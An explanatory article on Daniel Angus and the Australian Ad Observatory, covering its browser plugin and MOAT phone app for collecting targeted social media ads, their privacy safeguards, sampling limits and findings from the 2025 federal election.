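# Daniel Angus and the Australian Mobile Ad Observatory

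## Why the first ad audit missed what people see on their phones

Daniel Angus is Professor of Digital Communication at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Brisbane and director of its Digital Media Research Centre. He has a doctorate in computer science, and his research subjects include artificial intelligence, automation, misinformation and new ways of studying digital society, according to QUT's *Prof Daniel Angus*. He is one of five leaders of the Australian Ad Observatory, a project that collects the online ads its volunteers see in order to find out what platforms show to whom. The project belongs to the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S), which the Australian government funds through the Australian Research Council. The other leaders, according to ADM+S's *Australian Ad Observatory*, are Jean Burgess of QUT, Mark Andrejevic of Monash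 University, Christine Parker of the University of Melbourne and Nicholas Carah of the University of Queensland.

Phase 1 of the project, from October 2021 to March 2024, used a plugin that volunteers added to their web browser to record the ads in their Facebook feed. Phase 2, from 2024 to 2027, uses an Android app, MOAT, to record ads inside the Facebook, Instagram and TikTok apps on people's phones. The name "Australian Mobile Ad Observatory" comes from the app's code repository, which ADM+S's *The Australian Ad Observatory Project* lists as open-source software under the name "Mobile Ad Observatory". The project as a whole has kept its original name.

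### What ad libraries leave out

Anyone could once check a newspaper or a television channel for ads that broke the rules, because everyone saw the same ads. *Observing “tuned” advertising on digital platforms* (Carah, Hayden and colleagues, 2024), which Angus co-wrote, traces the regulation of advertising to this public visibility. Social media ads lack it because the platform picks them for each user from signals such as likes, comments, searches and time spent on a post, and an ad disappears once the user scrolls past. Researchers call an ad that only its intended audience can see a "dark ad". A regulator who opens Facebook to find out whether betting companies reach heavy gamblers there learns little, because the feed shows ads chosen for the regulator.

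The platforms have responded with ad libraries, searchable archives of the ads they have run. Carah and colleagues audited these archives with the Foundation for Alcohol Research and Education, an Australian public health group, and found that only those of Meta (Facebook and Instagram) and Alphabet (Google and YouTube) were at all comprehensive. Snapchat archived only American political ads, X archived only old political ads, and TikTok had no public archive. Meta kept political ads for seven years but removed all others as soon as their campaigns ended. Alphabet kept non-political ads searchable for 30 days and listed them under the company that had paid, so users could find ads for Captain Morgan rum only by searching for its parent company, Diageo. No platform gave access to deleted ads, and figures on spending and reach covered only political ads.

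Even for political ads, the platforms publish little detail. Angus, Andrejevic and colleagues pointed out in *Platform-Based Political Advertising* (2022) that an advertiser can aim a Facebook ad at a single suburb or postcode, while Meta's public dashboard gives locations only by state. They added that no independent body checks what the platforms publish.

Even a perfect ad library would omit the order and pace in which ads reach a particular person, which Carah and colleagues think matters most. They describe "tuned" advertising, in which the ad system keeps adjusting ad delivery as the user reacts, instead of matching an ad to a fixed category such as women aged 25 to 34. They took two of the Observatory's volunteers and plotted the alcohol ads each had received against all the other ads. One line climbed steadily, while the other had two steep jumps where alcohol ads had arrived in bursts.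 This difference would not show up in a simple count, or in a library with no record of individual viewers. Two people are too few to support conclusions about alcohol advertising in general, and the paper leaves open which pattern does more harm.

Facebook offers users an explanation for each ad through a menu item labelled "Why am I seeing this ad?". Each explanation covers one ad for one user at one moment. In *Exploring Facebook’s “Why Am I Seeing This Ad” Feature*, Angus, Burgess and colleagues (2023) noted that people outside the company know little about how the feature works across a whole population.

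### A plugin with two American ancestors

Researchers can get around the libraries by asking people to donate data from their own devices or accounts. Data donation is meant to provide what the team calls observability, the ability of outsiders to see what a platform shows to whom, and not only what the platform chooses to disclose. The Australian plugin extended one from New York University (NYU), which had extended one from ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom.

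ProPublica launched its plugin in September 2017, as one of its creators recalled in The Markup. The plugin recognised ads by the word "Sponsored" and copied their text and picture, then opened and copied Facebook's explanation of the targeting. In *Facebook blocks ad transparency tools*, from January 2019, ProPublica reported more than 16,000 participants and 100,000 political ads, and described how Facebook had blocked the collection. Facebook first added invisible letters to the word "Sponsored", so that people still read it normally but a program found "SpSonSsoSredS". Later it hid the same label in posts from friends, which the plugin then mistook for ads. Finally it added code that rejected any click on the explanation menu that did not come from a real mouse. Facebook said such plugins can expose people's information to bad actors. ProPublica replied that automated clicks still worked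 elsewhere on the site, such as for liking a page or playing a video.

Shortly before the 2020 US election, Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, the researchers in charge of NYU's Ad Observer plugin, Flux (2021) reported. In August 2021 it disabled their personal accounts and cut off their access to its data, accusing them of scraping, according to Bloomberg's *Facebook Disables Accounts Tied to NYU Research Project* (2021). Edelson denied any wrongdoing. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Researchers, Knight Institute Call on Facebook to Reinstate Researchers’ Accounts*, the pair's lawyers asked Facebook to restore the accounts.

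Facebook at first said that a privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection regulator, had required it to act. Euronews (2021) reported that a spokesman then withdrew that claim. In *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*, written to Mark Zuckerberg on the commission's behalf, Levine (2021) called the explanation inaccurate and said the agreement allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

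According to ADM+S, the Australian team started its own beta test that same month and launched the plugin in October. *The Australian Ad Observatory Technical and Data Report* (Angus, Obeid and colleagues, 2024) describes how it worked. When an ad appeared in a volunteer's Facebook feed, the plugin copied the text, the image or video, the metadata and Facebook's "Why am I seeing this?" explanation. It sent these to a server with demographic details the volunteer had supplied, such as age, gender and education, but not their name. Volunteers only had to browse as usual, and could look through the ads collected from their feeds on a dashboard. Software read the text in images and looked for logos, so the researchers could search the whole collection for a brand or topic.

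That logo search produced the project's first political finding. Before the May 2022 federal election, it found an ad with the logos of Labor, the Liberal National Party and the Greens. The ad pointed to a website without the disclosure of party affiliation that electoral rules require. Journalists at the ABC, the national broadcaster and a partner in the project, traced the site to a candidate of One Nation, a right-wing party. One Nation dropped the candidate, and the Australian Electoral Commission opened an investigation. A keyword search of an ad library could easily have missed such an ad. Edelson had complained to ProPublica that Facebook's search tool for researchers could find ads only on subjects they already had in mind.

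By the end of phase 1, the plugin had gathered 328,107 unique ads from 1,909 participants, which ADM+S calls the largest known collection of the targeted ads that Australians encounter on Facebook. Carah and colleagues report 737,418 observations, each being one appearance of an ad in one person's feed. In the earlier technical report, Angus and colleagues count 728,925 observations of 279,450 distinct ads in the year to 6 December 2022. The later totals add some 48,700 ads but only about 8,500 observations, which is possible only if the team changed how it counted, since every new ad needs at least one observation. The collection is clearly large, but its exact size is somewhat uncertain.

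### Where the collection broke down

Facebook's defences against ad blockers also hindered the plugin, which had to recognise an ad before it could copy it. Each time Facebook changed its page code, the plugin could stop recognising ads until its developers updated it. Collection dropped sharply around July 2022 and had gaps between September and October.

The plugin never found any ads for about a third of the people who signed up. Facebook had given them a different version of its page, and Angus and colleagues could not establish why. The researchers had counted 2,012 sign-ups by March 2023, so perhaps 1,340 people had contributed any ads.

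Some of the ads the audit collected were incomplete. The team could read a button such as "Shop now" or "Sign up" in only 179,098 of the 728,925 observations, but believes many more ads had one. Facebook had jumbled the lettering of some buttons and drawn others as graphics. This is a loss for research on alcohol or gambling, because the button takes a person from the ad to the purchase.

Contributions were also very uneven. Most contributors (1,052) gave between one and 1,000 ads, while one person gave 25,788, or about 3.5 per cent of that year's observations. Angus and colleagues therefore break the collection down by observation rather than by person. Their age chart shows how many ads came from people over 65, not how many people over 65 took part. This avoids giving weight to volunteers who donated almost nothing, but it also means that a few heavy Facebook users can skew the result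 for a whole age group, and the chart doesn't show when this has happened.

The audit was also limited by who volunteered. Sign-ups jumped in April and May 2022, when the ABC's election coverage linked to the plugin, and the volunteers came to resemble the ABC's online audience, which is typically middle-aged or older, left-leaning and university-educated. Angus and colleagues compared their observations with estimates of Facebook's Australian users from Statista, a market data company. Age and gender matched fairly well overall, but the sample had too few women under 45 and too many men over 55. The volunteers had more degrees than the population in the 2021 census and leaned further towards progressive parties than voters did in 2022. Some rural and regional areas, including central and western Queensland, had few volunteers. The audit could therefore have largely missed a weeks-long campaign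 aimed at young mothers or at conservative voters in the outback.

The plugin worked in Chrome, Firefox and Edge on desktop and laptop computers. ADM+S told people who wanted to join that it did not work in Safari, or on any phone or tablet. Angus and colleagues acknowledge that this also made their sample older, because younger people are more likely to use social media on a phone.

It is hard to estimate how much advertising this excluded. *Gamifying Private and Ethical Ad Donation* (Copeland, Charles and colleagues, 2022), a proposal from an ADM+S hackathon, puts the share of ads that reach people on mobile devices at 94 per cent for Facebook and effectively 100 per cent for Instagram and TikTok. It gives no source, and the figures are four years old. But even if only three-quarters of Facebook's ads went to phones, phase 1 would still have drawn its whole collection from the remaining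 quarter, and nothing from any other platform. The team also could not find out whether the ads on phones differed from those on laptops, since it had no phone ads to compare.

### From the browser to the phone

MOAT runs on the phone and records what appears on the screen instead of reading a web page's code. The team developed it with the Australian Internet Observatory, a national research infrastructure partnership of which Angus is a founding member, according to AACTA Festival's *Daniel Angus*. MOAT reached Google's app store in May 2024, if AppGoblin's copy of the store listing, *Mobile Observation Ad Toolkit*, is right.

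The app's makers have not settled on one full name for it. ADM+S's privacy policy is titled *The Mobile Observation Ad Toolkit*, but the policy's web address has "Australian Mobile Ad Toolkit". The name is "Mobile Ad Observatory Toolkit" on the project's own page and "Mobile Observation Toolkit" in ADM+S's *The Australian Internet Observatory* (2025). Angus, Gruzd and Mai (2026) write "Mobile Observation of Advertising Toolkit" in *Computational Infrastructures for the Collection and Study of Digital Platform-Based Political Advertising*.

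Several of ADM+S's aims for phase 2 address the plugin's faults. The team wanted to follow ads across platforms and work with diverse groups of Australians, including undecided voters in marginal electorates before the May 2025 federal election. It also planned to identify political ads and ads for harmful products automatically, and to compare the platform's and the user's explanations of why an ad appears with the one its own observations supported. Phase 1 had no participants under 18. In October 2025 the project began seeking volunteers aged 16 to 24 and added YouTube to its list of platforms, according to ADM+S's *Research seeking young Australians to take part in a digital advertising study* (2025).

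A further aim is to study ads put together by generative AI. Platforms were already assembling ads from pictures, video, text and buttons uploaded by the advertiser, with a model learning which combination works on which user. Carah and colleagues expected the next step to be ads made on demand, with the model choosing the people, skin tones, clothes, setting and wording to suit the viewer. A local bar's ad might show its drinks in a different interior to each customer. Google had by then announced a tool that would remix an advertiser's material for each audience. ADM+S writes of media in which there are "no longer either shared flows of content, nor stable texts". Ad libraries store finished ads. If the platform makes a new version for each viewer, there may be no finished ad to store, and the only record is what appeared on somebody's screen.

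## How the app captures an ad on a phone

A browser extension can read the code of any page the browser loads, including Facebook on a laptop. But people on phones mostly use the Facebook app, which fetches and displays posts without a browser, so an extension cannot read them. Security features in Android and iOS also stop a research app from reading what is inside the Facebook app. The team could not adapt the plugin for phones and had to replace it.

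In *Beyond the Black Box*, Zerrer, Pressmann and colleagues review other ways of tracking phone use, most of which don't capture the content either. A proxy server, which passes on all traffic between a phone and the internet, can log which apps and web addresses a person uses. A tracking app can record that someone spent twenty minutes on Instagram, but not what they saw there. For websites, researchers can later download the pages at the logged addresses. But content inside apps has no general equivalent of a web address, and an ad chosen for one person may be gone by the time anyone looks for it.

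The platform has to display the ad in a form the user can read. Mamaev, Angus and colleagues (2026) explain in *Building National Research Infrastructure for Digital Platform Observability at Scale* that their tools collect what reaches the user's screen rather than what the platform gives researchers.

### Screenshots by hand

The simplest way to collect what is on a screen is to ask people for screenshots. *Screenshot methodologies to collect and analyse social media platform advertising* (Hayden, Carah and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of exposure to ads from industries such as alcohol, fast food and gambling. Over two weeks, 204 Australians aged 18 to 25 texted the researchers screenshots of 5,169 ads, which is about 25 each, or fewer than two a day.

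The participants almost certainly scrolled past many more. *Crepe* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested an automatic collector on Instagram Story ads, the short sponsored pictures and videos that appear between the Stories of accounts a user follows. Seven people ran it for one to three days each, 13 days in all, and it collected 358 ads, or about 28 per person per day, from one ad format in one app. The comparison is rough, since seven people are very few and the Australians may have skipped ads for products that seemed irrelevant to the study. Still, they would have had to skip a lot of ads to explain a gap of more than tenfold.

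Capturing ads by hand also biases the selection. Someone has to notice the ad, decide it counts and take a screenshot before scrolling on, so the collection will favour striking ads over ones people barely register.

Knowing which ads people notice is still useful. In a second study, Hayden and colleagues asked 30 young people to take screenshots of alcohol ads for a month and then interpret them in an interview. Each participant also invited two friends to collect ads over a weekend that included a party, a festival or a night out. The interviews connected the ads to the participants' own drinking, which a capture tool can't do by itself.

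For a third study, Hayden and colleagues moved to an automated app but kept the conversations. Participants, including Hayden, collected ads from Facebook for a week and then discussed them with a researcher. The app recorded ads whether or not anyone had noticed them, and could detect how long each one stayed on the screen. This let the researchers observe one of the signals that the ad system responds to. Time on screen is an imperfect measure of attention, because the viewer can be looking elsewhere.

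### One ad's path through MOAT

Suppose a study participant is scrolling through Instagram and comes to an ad for a betting company. They have already registered in MOAT, accepted an information sheet and answered mostly optional questions about things like their age range, postcode and income. The app is recording the screen in the background.

MOAT sorts the recording by app before analysing it, because most of what happens on a phone has nothing to do with social media ads and analysing all of it would waste processing power. To do this, it uses an accessibility service, an Android feature built to help disabled users, which lets one app detect activity in another. ADM+S explains in the app's privacy policy that the service alerts MOAT when a window or a distinct part of the display changes. MOAT then reads the package name, the identifier Android uses for the app on the screen, and checks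 whether the study covers that app. If the participant has switched to a banking app, for example, MOAT discards the recording, and it doesn't keep a list of the apps they have visited.

Instagram is on the list, so the app analyses the images in the recording to separate the betting ad from the organic content around it, such as a friend's holiday photos. According to Mamaev and colleagues, the app does this on the phone and deletes whatever it does not recognise as an ad. In *Charting the Rise of Third-Party Social Media Advertising*, a set of notes on a talk by Angus, Bruns (2025) treats this filter as MOAT's improvement on earlier screen-recording apps.

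Neither the privacy policy nor the article by Mamaev and colleagues specifies which visual cues the app uses. One likely cue is the word "Sponsored", which ProPublica's plugin looked for.

The betting ad then enters an album inside the app. The participant can look through the album, delete anything they want to keep private and send the rest. In the alcohol study for which ADM+S wrote the policy, the images went to a server at QUT. Software then reads the text in each image, analyses the picture with computer vision and stores the results in a database that researchers search through a dashboard. They can look up who else received the betting ad, how often and when. Mamaev and colleagues emphasise order, repetition and timing because totals can hide the bursts of ads that the team had already found in the plugin's data.

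MOAT divides work between phone and server as a compromise between two designs for screen recording described by Zerrer and colleagues. In one, the phone sends its screenshots or video to the researchers, who get rich data but also a great deal of private material. In the other, the phone analyses the recording itself and uploads only the results, which protects privacy but gives researchers less detail. MOAT filters on the phone, as in the second design, but uploads the full image of each ad. The team can then ask new questions about old ads, which it could not do if the phone had sent only a label such as "gambling".

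### How often it makes mistakes

Mamaev and colleagues report about one false positive, an image that is not an ad, in every 10,000 ads donated. Researchers remove these by hand. At that rate, a collection as large as phase 1's would contain around 74. Participants can delete images before sending them, so some mistakes may never reach the researchers, and the software's own error rate could be higher.

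The article gives no corresponding figure for ads that the app fails to recognise. That figure matters more for most research questions. A filter can achieve very few false positives by keeping only the most obvious ads, but it will then miss many others. Missing ads at random would shrink the collection but leave the mix of ads about right. But if MOAT missed more video ads than picture ads, it would understate advertising on TikTok relative to Facebook. The team could measure this fairly easily by asking a few volunteers for complete recordings of an hour's scrolling, counting the ads by eye and comparing the count with what MOAT had kept.

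### Two other ways to read a screen

ScreenLife Capture, an open-source Android app, does not filter what it captures. It takes a screenshot every five seconds by default, whatever app is open, then encrypts the images and uploads them overnight. Its developers tested it on 20 students in Singapore for two weeks and collected 743,498 screenshots. Software blurred faces and removed names and numbers, but it missed too much, so a team member had to check the images by eye at 1,000 to 1,500 an hour. At that rate, checking the whole set would take about 500 to 740 hours.

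For a study of ads, nearly all of that labour would go on images without ads. A screenshot every five seconds can also miss an ad that someone scrolls past in two. ScreenLife Capture does preserve context, though. Its images can show that a beer ad came straight after a friend's party photos, or what share of a feed was advertising. MOAT deletes the surrounding posts to protect participants and the people they know, so it loses that evidence.

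Crepe, which Lu and colleagues built, uses the structure of the interface instead of its pixels. The accessibility service that MOAT uses to detect which app is open can also supply a description of everything on the screen, including each element's text and its position relative to the others. To collect advertisers' names, for example, a researcher taps on one. Crepe then generates several rules that would identify that element by features such as its type, wording and neighbouring elements. A language model selects the rule that best fits the researcher's description of the target. On participants' phones, Crepe applies the rule each time the screen changes in the chosen app.

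Lu and colleagues argue that using rules is more reliable than image recognition, because a rule always gives the same result on the same screen. The app also seems to use little power. Of the six participants who could find its battery use, four reported 2 per cent or less, although the other two reported 9 and 14 per cent.

The tested version of Crepe collected only text, which is a drawback for research on advertising. Much of an ad's content is in its picture or video, and a regulator who wants to know whether a vodka ad appeals to teenagers has to see it. Crepe's rules can also stop working when an app update rearranges the screen, and researchers then have to write new ones mid-study.

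### What the screen leaves out

The plugin copied Facebook's "Why am I seeing this ad?" explanation along with each ad. On a phone the explanation is behind a menu, so a recording of ordinary scrolling will not include it. MOAT can show that a person received an ad, but researchers have to find the reason another way, for instance by comparing the people who received it with those who did not.

A screenshot also lacks the code behind the ad, so it may show a "Learn more" button but not the website address the button leads to. In 2022, a website address led ABC journalists to the One Nation candidate. The image also has no identification number that researchers could look up in an ad library. They can still try to match ads by their wording, pictures and advertiser, which is useful because the libraries include spending figures for political ads and phones don't display those figures. In their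 2026 chapter on tools for studying political advertising, Angus and colleagues present MOAT alongside PoliDashboard, a web app that tracks political ads on Meta's platforms in near real time. Angus also presented the two together in the talk that Bruns attended.

In other respects, the screen is a better source than the code. Hidden letters and jumbled buttons in the code hampered the earlier plugins, but they should not affect MOAT because the words on the screen still have to look normal to the user.

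If a platform reworded its ad label, moved it or made it much fainter, MOAT's software might stop recognising ads until the developers adjusted it. Platforms often test new layouts on some of their users first, so ads could go missing from one participant's album but not from another's. The researchers might then mistake the effect of a new layout for a change in targeting.

Android can also interrupt collection by closing background apps to save resources. Lu and colleagues suspect that this happened to one of their participants about 30 hours into the test, and Crepe collected nothing more until they noticed and asked the participant to check the app. In the data, such a gap looks the same as a day without ads. Lu and colleagues then had Crepe send a signal every ten minutes and emailed participants when the signals stopped. MOAT faces the same risk because it also has to stay open in the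 background.

MOAT does not run on iPhones, so Lu and colleagues lent Android phones to three of their seven participants, but few people will scroll on a borrowed phone exactly as they do on their own. MOAT also depends on Google, which controls Android and the store that distributes the app. Google sells the ads on YouTube, which the project now studies.

### The app and the AIO platform in 2026

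AppGoblin, a website that tracks apps, estimates that MOAT has had about 1,200 installs and has 138 monthly active users. It dates the latest update to 20 February 2026. MOAT has probably reached fewer people than the plugin, which gathered ads from 1,909, and some people who installed MOAT may not have donated any ads. The alcohol study asked people to collect ads for only two weeks, and people who have finished a study have little reason to keep the app running, so the low number of active users is less of a concern.

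MOAT is the version of the AIO's framework for recording phone screens that is set to look for ads. Researchers can set the framework to look for other kinds of content. The AIO also offers a browser extension and a system for "data download packages", the archives of personal data that users can request from a platform. Those archives include some advertising data, so researchers who collected both the archives and MOAT data might find some of the ads that MOAT misses.

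Researchers who wanted such tools have usually needed their own programmers. The Australian Internet Observatory (AIO) plans to change that with a shared platform, which was due to open in August 2026. According to its *2026 Mid-Point Co-Design Overview* (2026), researchers will be able to register a project, choose the platforms to study, set up the pages that brief participants and explore the results without writing code. Mamaev and colleagues add that projects need ethics approval before they collect data. Each research group owns its data and decides who else may use it, they write. The self-service version is for smaller projects that need no special configuration, and the AIO's developers will work directly with a few large ones.

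There seems to be demand for it. The AIO surveyed 105 people in the second half of 2025, most of them at universities. Of these, 58 per cent wanted to study Instagram, 52 per cent wanted to study TikTok, and about half were interested in data donation. The AIO recruited them largely through its own networks, so the figures probably overstate interest among social scientists in general.

The Australian government and six universities are funding the AIO until 2028. After that, it may have to charge researchers some of the cost, which Mamaev and colleagues admit could bring back the inequality between rich and poor research groups that the AIO was meant to reduce. The quality of the data also depends on funding, because the developers have to keep adapting MOAT as the platforms change their apps.

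## What the method asks of participants and whom it leaves out

A screen recorder on one person's phone also captures other people. Someone might send a friend a selfie in a private message without knowing that the friend's phone is recording. In *ScreenLife Capture*, Yee, Yu and colleagues discuss this problem for their own app, which keeps everything on the screen. After consulting their university's ethics board, they masked faces and names, because their research did not need these details and the people concerned had never agreed to take part. They also had to consider what to do if a screenshot showed signs of abuse, self-harm or a crime.

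MOAT avoids most of these problems by keeping only ads. But it still has to record the screen to find them, so participants and the people they know depend on a series of safeguards.

### What each safeguard leaves open

MOAT discards recordings of any app outside the study. This protects WhatsApp conversations, but the study covers Instagram, so the image filter has to recognise that private messages there are not ads and delete them. Mamaev and colleagues report a very low rate of false positives, which suggests that few images of these messages get through. If one does, the harm depends on what it shows, and the person in it has no way of finding out that it was kept.

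Participants can catch these mistakes when they review their album, if they look closely enough. At the rate Crepe collected Instagram Story ads, an album would hold almost 400 images from these ads alone after two weeks. A participant who checks the first 50 and finds only ads may well send the rest without looking at them. Some genuine ads also show private individuals, such as small business owners, and Angus and colleagues say they take care to protect these people's privacy too.

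Encryption protects the stored images from a thief who doesn't have the key, but not from misuse by someone who does. ADM+S limits access to the researcher and supervisory team, but also tells participants that future research may use their data. Participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and the team promises to then destroy everything it has collected about them. To do that, it has to track down any copies it has shared, and it cannot take back published findings.

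The alcohol study also went through ethics review at the University of Queensland, which gives participants someone outside the research team to complain to. Review is particularly important for bystanders, because nobody asks for their consent and the committee has to consider their interests. But the committee is judging a plan, so it can't know in advance how often the software will make mistakes.

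### Whether the data can identify someone

The app's privacy policy contradicts itself on whether the data collected could identify participants. In it, ADM+S says that it does not collect their name, email address or "any detail that could be used to personally identify you", but later describes the stored data as "re-identifiable" and gives this as the reason for encrypting it.

Part of the explanation may be that the policy covers both an app and a study. Even if the app does not ask for a name, the researchers must know who the participants are, because they contact them by email, text message or Messenger, interview them and pay them. The researchers assign pseudonyms, and "re-identifiable" probably means that someone can still match a pseudonym to a person. The team needs such a link to honour withdrawals, because it cannot delete a participant's ads without knowing which ones are theirs.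 Some of the wording may also predate the app, since the policy refers at one point to installing "the browser plugin".

Even if the researchers destroyed every link to a name, the data might still identify one person. The app asks for gender, postcode, age range, education, income, employment, residency status, Indigenous status and party preference, although participants can decline to give most of these. In a hypothetical postcode with 4,000 adults, 350 might be women aged 25 to 34. If a tenth of those women are in a particular income bracket, and one in eight of that group supports the Greens, only four or five women fit the description. If one of them was shown ads for a wedding venue in the next town and a course for dental nurses, that could be enough for a colleague to recognise her. Angus and colleagues acknowledged in their report on phase 1 that a combination of anonymous details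 could identify someone, and they undertook not to publish anything that would allow this.

Leaving the questions blank offers only partial protection, because the ads contain clues about the viewer. Chen, Tag and colleagues, including Angus, tested this in *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), using more than 435,000 ad observations from 891 of the plugin's volunteers. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google AI model, describe each ad, guess the viewer's characteristics from each browsing session and then combine the guesses. The model got the gender right for 75 per cent of people, whereas guessing "male" every time would have been right for 64 per cent. It chose the correct age bracket out of seven for 41 per cent, about twice the score from always guessing the most common bracket, and its average error was less than one bracket. On income, it did no better than always guessing the most common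 category.

Chen and colleagues also claim that an AI model can predict political preference from ads, but their evidence for this is weaker. The model was right for 40 per cent of the volunteers, compared with 20 per cent for random guesses weighted by national preferences. However, 37 per cent of the volunteers preferred Labor, so anyone who knew that could have done almost as well by answering "Labor" every time.

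Newer models may be better at this. In a smaller test on 100 browsing sessions, OpenAI's GPT-5 identified gender correctly in 76 per cent and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 60 per cent. Phone ads may contain more or fewer clues than desktop ads. The guesses don't include names, but a participant's ads may still give a fair indication of their age and gender even if they decline to state them. ADM+S could make the policy accurate by saying that the app does not ask for names but that the answers and ads together might identify someone.

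### Consent as a series of choices

Participants cannot know when they sign up which ads they will receive, so a signature at the start is a weak form of consent. Hayden and colleagues propose "scaffolded consent", which builds up during the study. Participants first read an explanation and agree to take part. Training videos or introductory sessions then show them what to capture and what to leave out, and at the end they decide which images to send. The approach comes from "scrollback" interviews, in which a researcher and a participant look back through the participant's social media profile together.

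Hayden and colleagues also treat participants as co-analysts because they consider people experts on their own experience of advertising. A participant might know, for example, that a run of alcohol ads began after they looked up bars for a friend's birthday. A researcher with only the images could easily mistake the ads for a campaign aimed at heavy drinkers.

Part of the argument is that people already take screenshots to show their friends and understand the etiquette. This applies better to manual screenshots than to MOAT. Someone taking a screenshot chooses each image as they take it, while MOAT captures every ad it recognises and leaves participants to search for anything they want to remove.

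The review also gives participants a chance to remove the most revealing ads. Someone who gambles heavily may receive a lot of betting ads and delete them out of embarrassment. The study would then underestimate gambling advertising among the people for whom it matters most. The researchers could gauge the size of this problem if the app sent them the number of ads each person deleted, without the ads themselves.

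These choices take time. Keusch (2024), in lecture slides on tracking apps, describes a trade-off between informed consent and the burden on participants that arises because European data protection law requires several consent steps. Burden can make people drop out even when the task is simple. In *Balancing Richness and Compliance in Digital Trace Data Donations*, a randomised experiment, more people dropped out when researchers asked for a longer period of their Facebook and Instagram data, largely because the platforms took longer to deliver it.

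The alcohol study pays participants, but its documents give different amounts. ADM+S's policy offers $100, while the University of Queensland's *Participant Information Sheet* (2024) offers $200 for what appears to be the same work: two weeks of collecting ads and an interview of about an hour. Both documents carry the same ethics number. Payment can attract people with no particular interest in advertising, which should make the sample more varied. It also puts more pressure on people who are short of money, who might accept a screen recorder they would otherwise refuse. ADM+S promises no penalty for withdrawing, but does not specify whether someone who leaves after a week still gets paid.

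### Legal risks in publishing the ads

Advertisers own the copyright in most of what MOAT collects. In phase 1 the team relied on the fair dealing exception for research and study in Australia's Copyright Act. Angus and colleagues argue that the ads are not highly artistic works that their creators are likely to feel a deep personal connection to, and that getting a licence from every advertiser would be unreasonably burdensome. The burden is hard to dispute, since the plugin's collection holds more than 300,000 ads.

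Defamation is a more practical worry, because the team has to be right about who placed an ad before accusing anyone of breaking the law. Some gambling ads in the plugin's data used the branding of legal betting companies that had not placed them. A researcher who relied on the logo would have accused the wrong company. To avoid this, the team can follow the ad's link. A website address ending in ".com.au" requires an Australian Business Number, which researchers can check against the registers of licensed operators. MOAT's screenshots do not contain the link, so this check is harder for ads from phones.

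Showing a scam ad in a paper or a talk can also expose more people to the scam. The team adds a prominent caption to make clear that it does not endorse the ad, and sometimes a watermark, depending on where the ad will appear and who will see it.

### Who agrees to be recorded

MOAT excludes iPhone users, and Android users must install a screen recorder. Asensio, Bosch and Roberts (2025), in *What is the best way of collecting data donations?*, give some idea of how many people the recorder might put off. They asked 872 members of a Swiss survey panel to share usage figures their phones already keep, such as the time spent in each app. They randomly assigned people to send screenshots, send a video recording or type in the figures. Very few people sent screenshots or videos, but almost two-thirds of those asked to type in their figures did so. Those who donated were younger and more comfortable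 with technology.

The panel was a probability sample, with members selected by chance, so their refusals are more informative than refusals from enthusiastic volunteers would be. People may still have refused as much because of the effort as because of privacy concerns. MOAT saves participants effort by capturing ads automatically, but it requires far more intrusive access than a screenshot of usage figures. Researchers also can't use the popular option of having participants type in the data, because people won't type out every ad they see.

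People who do agree may behave differently while the app is running. Yee and colleagues interviewed the 20 students who had tested ScreenLife Capture. The students were more aware of what they did on their phones, and several felt uncomfortable at first. For one, this had worn off by the fifth or sixth day. Another still felt watched after deleting the app. Some paused the recording or switched to a laptop for banking, arguments with a partner or sexual content. One student cut down on certain social media to avoid looking like an excessive user, and another looked up fewer people online.

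Participants in a MOAT study may feel less exposed, since the researchers receive only ads. But small changes in behaviour could affect the results, because ad systems respond to what people search for and linger on. Someone who avoids gambling pages while the app is running may get fewer gambling ads. The interviews probably understate the discomfort most people would feel, since all 20 students had agreed to have their screens recorded. The students told Yee and colleagues they had cooperated partly because they trusted a university. People who don't trust universities are likely to be missing from these studies.

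### What a small panel can establish

If researchers recruit 100 people and find an ad for an unlicensed online casino on five of their phones, they have shown that the platform delivered the ad to at least five people, and on which dates. If the platform had told a regulator that it blocked all such ads, finding one on even a single phone would disprove that claim.

The share of Australians who saw the ad may not be 5 per cent. Even if the researchers had picked the 100 people at random from the whole population, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 11 per cent. The real uncertainty is greater because everyone in the panel owns an Android phone and was willing to have it recorded.

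Finding no casino ads would prove even less. With a random sample of 100, an ad could have reached up to about 3 per cent of a population of 20 million adults, or 600,000 people, without appearing on any of the phones. If the advertiser had targeted a single postcode, the panel might not include anyone who lived there.

Comparisons over time within the same panel are safer. If the same 100 people receive twice as many alcohol ads on Fridays as on Mondays, the difference can't come from who is on the panel, although other Australians might not see the same pattern.

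Researchers can correct some of the imbalance by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, and Angus and colleagues suggest doing this with the plugin's data. Weighting works poorly when a group is very small. Of the 891 volunteers whose ads Chen and colleagues analysed, only 28 preferred the Liberal–National Coalition, which won more than a third of first-preference votes in 2022. Each of the 28 would have to count for about eleven people, so one unusual feed could distort the result for the whole group. Researchers also cannot weight for willingness to be recorded, because people who refuse donate no ads.

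## What the phones recorded in the 2025 election and what Angus concluded

The federal election of 3 May 2025 was the first that the team followed with MOAT. They recruited 106 people in key electorates and paid them to collect the ads they saw on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The McKinnon Foundation, a philanthropic body, funded the recruitment. In *ADM+S Submission to the Senate Select Committee on Information Integrity*, Angus, Andrejevic and colleagues (2025) reported 22,370 ads, of which they classified 580 as political.

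For spending and impressions, the team used PoliDashboard's figures from Meta's ad library. An impression is one display of an ad on one screen.

### Five or six political ads each

The collection averages 211 ads per person. The submission gives the period as four weeks in one place and two weeks in another. ADM+S (2025), a report of Angus's evidence to the Senate, also gives four weeks. The average would be seven or eight ads per person a day over four weeks, or 15 over two.

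Both figures are low compared with the 28 a day that Crepe collected from Instagram Stories alone. Some election volunteers may have rarely opened the three apps, and any who installed MOAT late would have lowered the average. MOAT may also have missed ads or stopped running in the background.

Figures from the ad library give another reason to suspect that MOAT missed some ads. According to PoliDashboard, Labor's ads had about 653 million impressions on Meta's platforms between 1 January and 3 May, and the Coalition's had 601 million. Together, that is about 63 impressions for each of 20 million adults, or 14 in an average four weeks. The phones recorded between five and six political ads per person from all advertisers, in contested seats during the busiest part of the campaign. The comparison is crude, because a few heavy Facebook users account for many impressions, the totals include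 state and local candidates, and the team may have counted a repeated ad only once.

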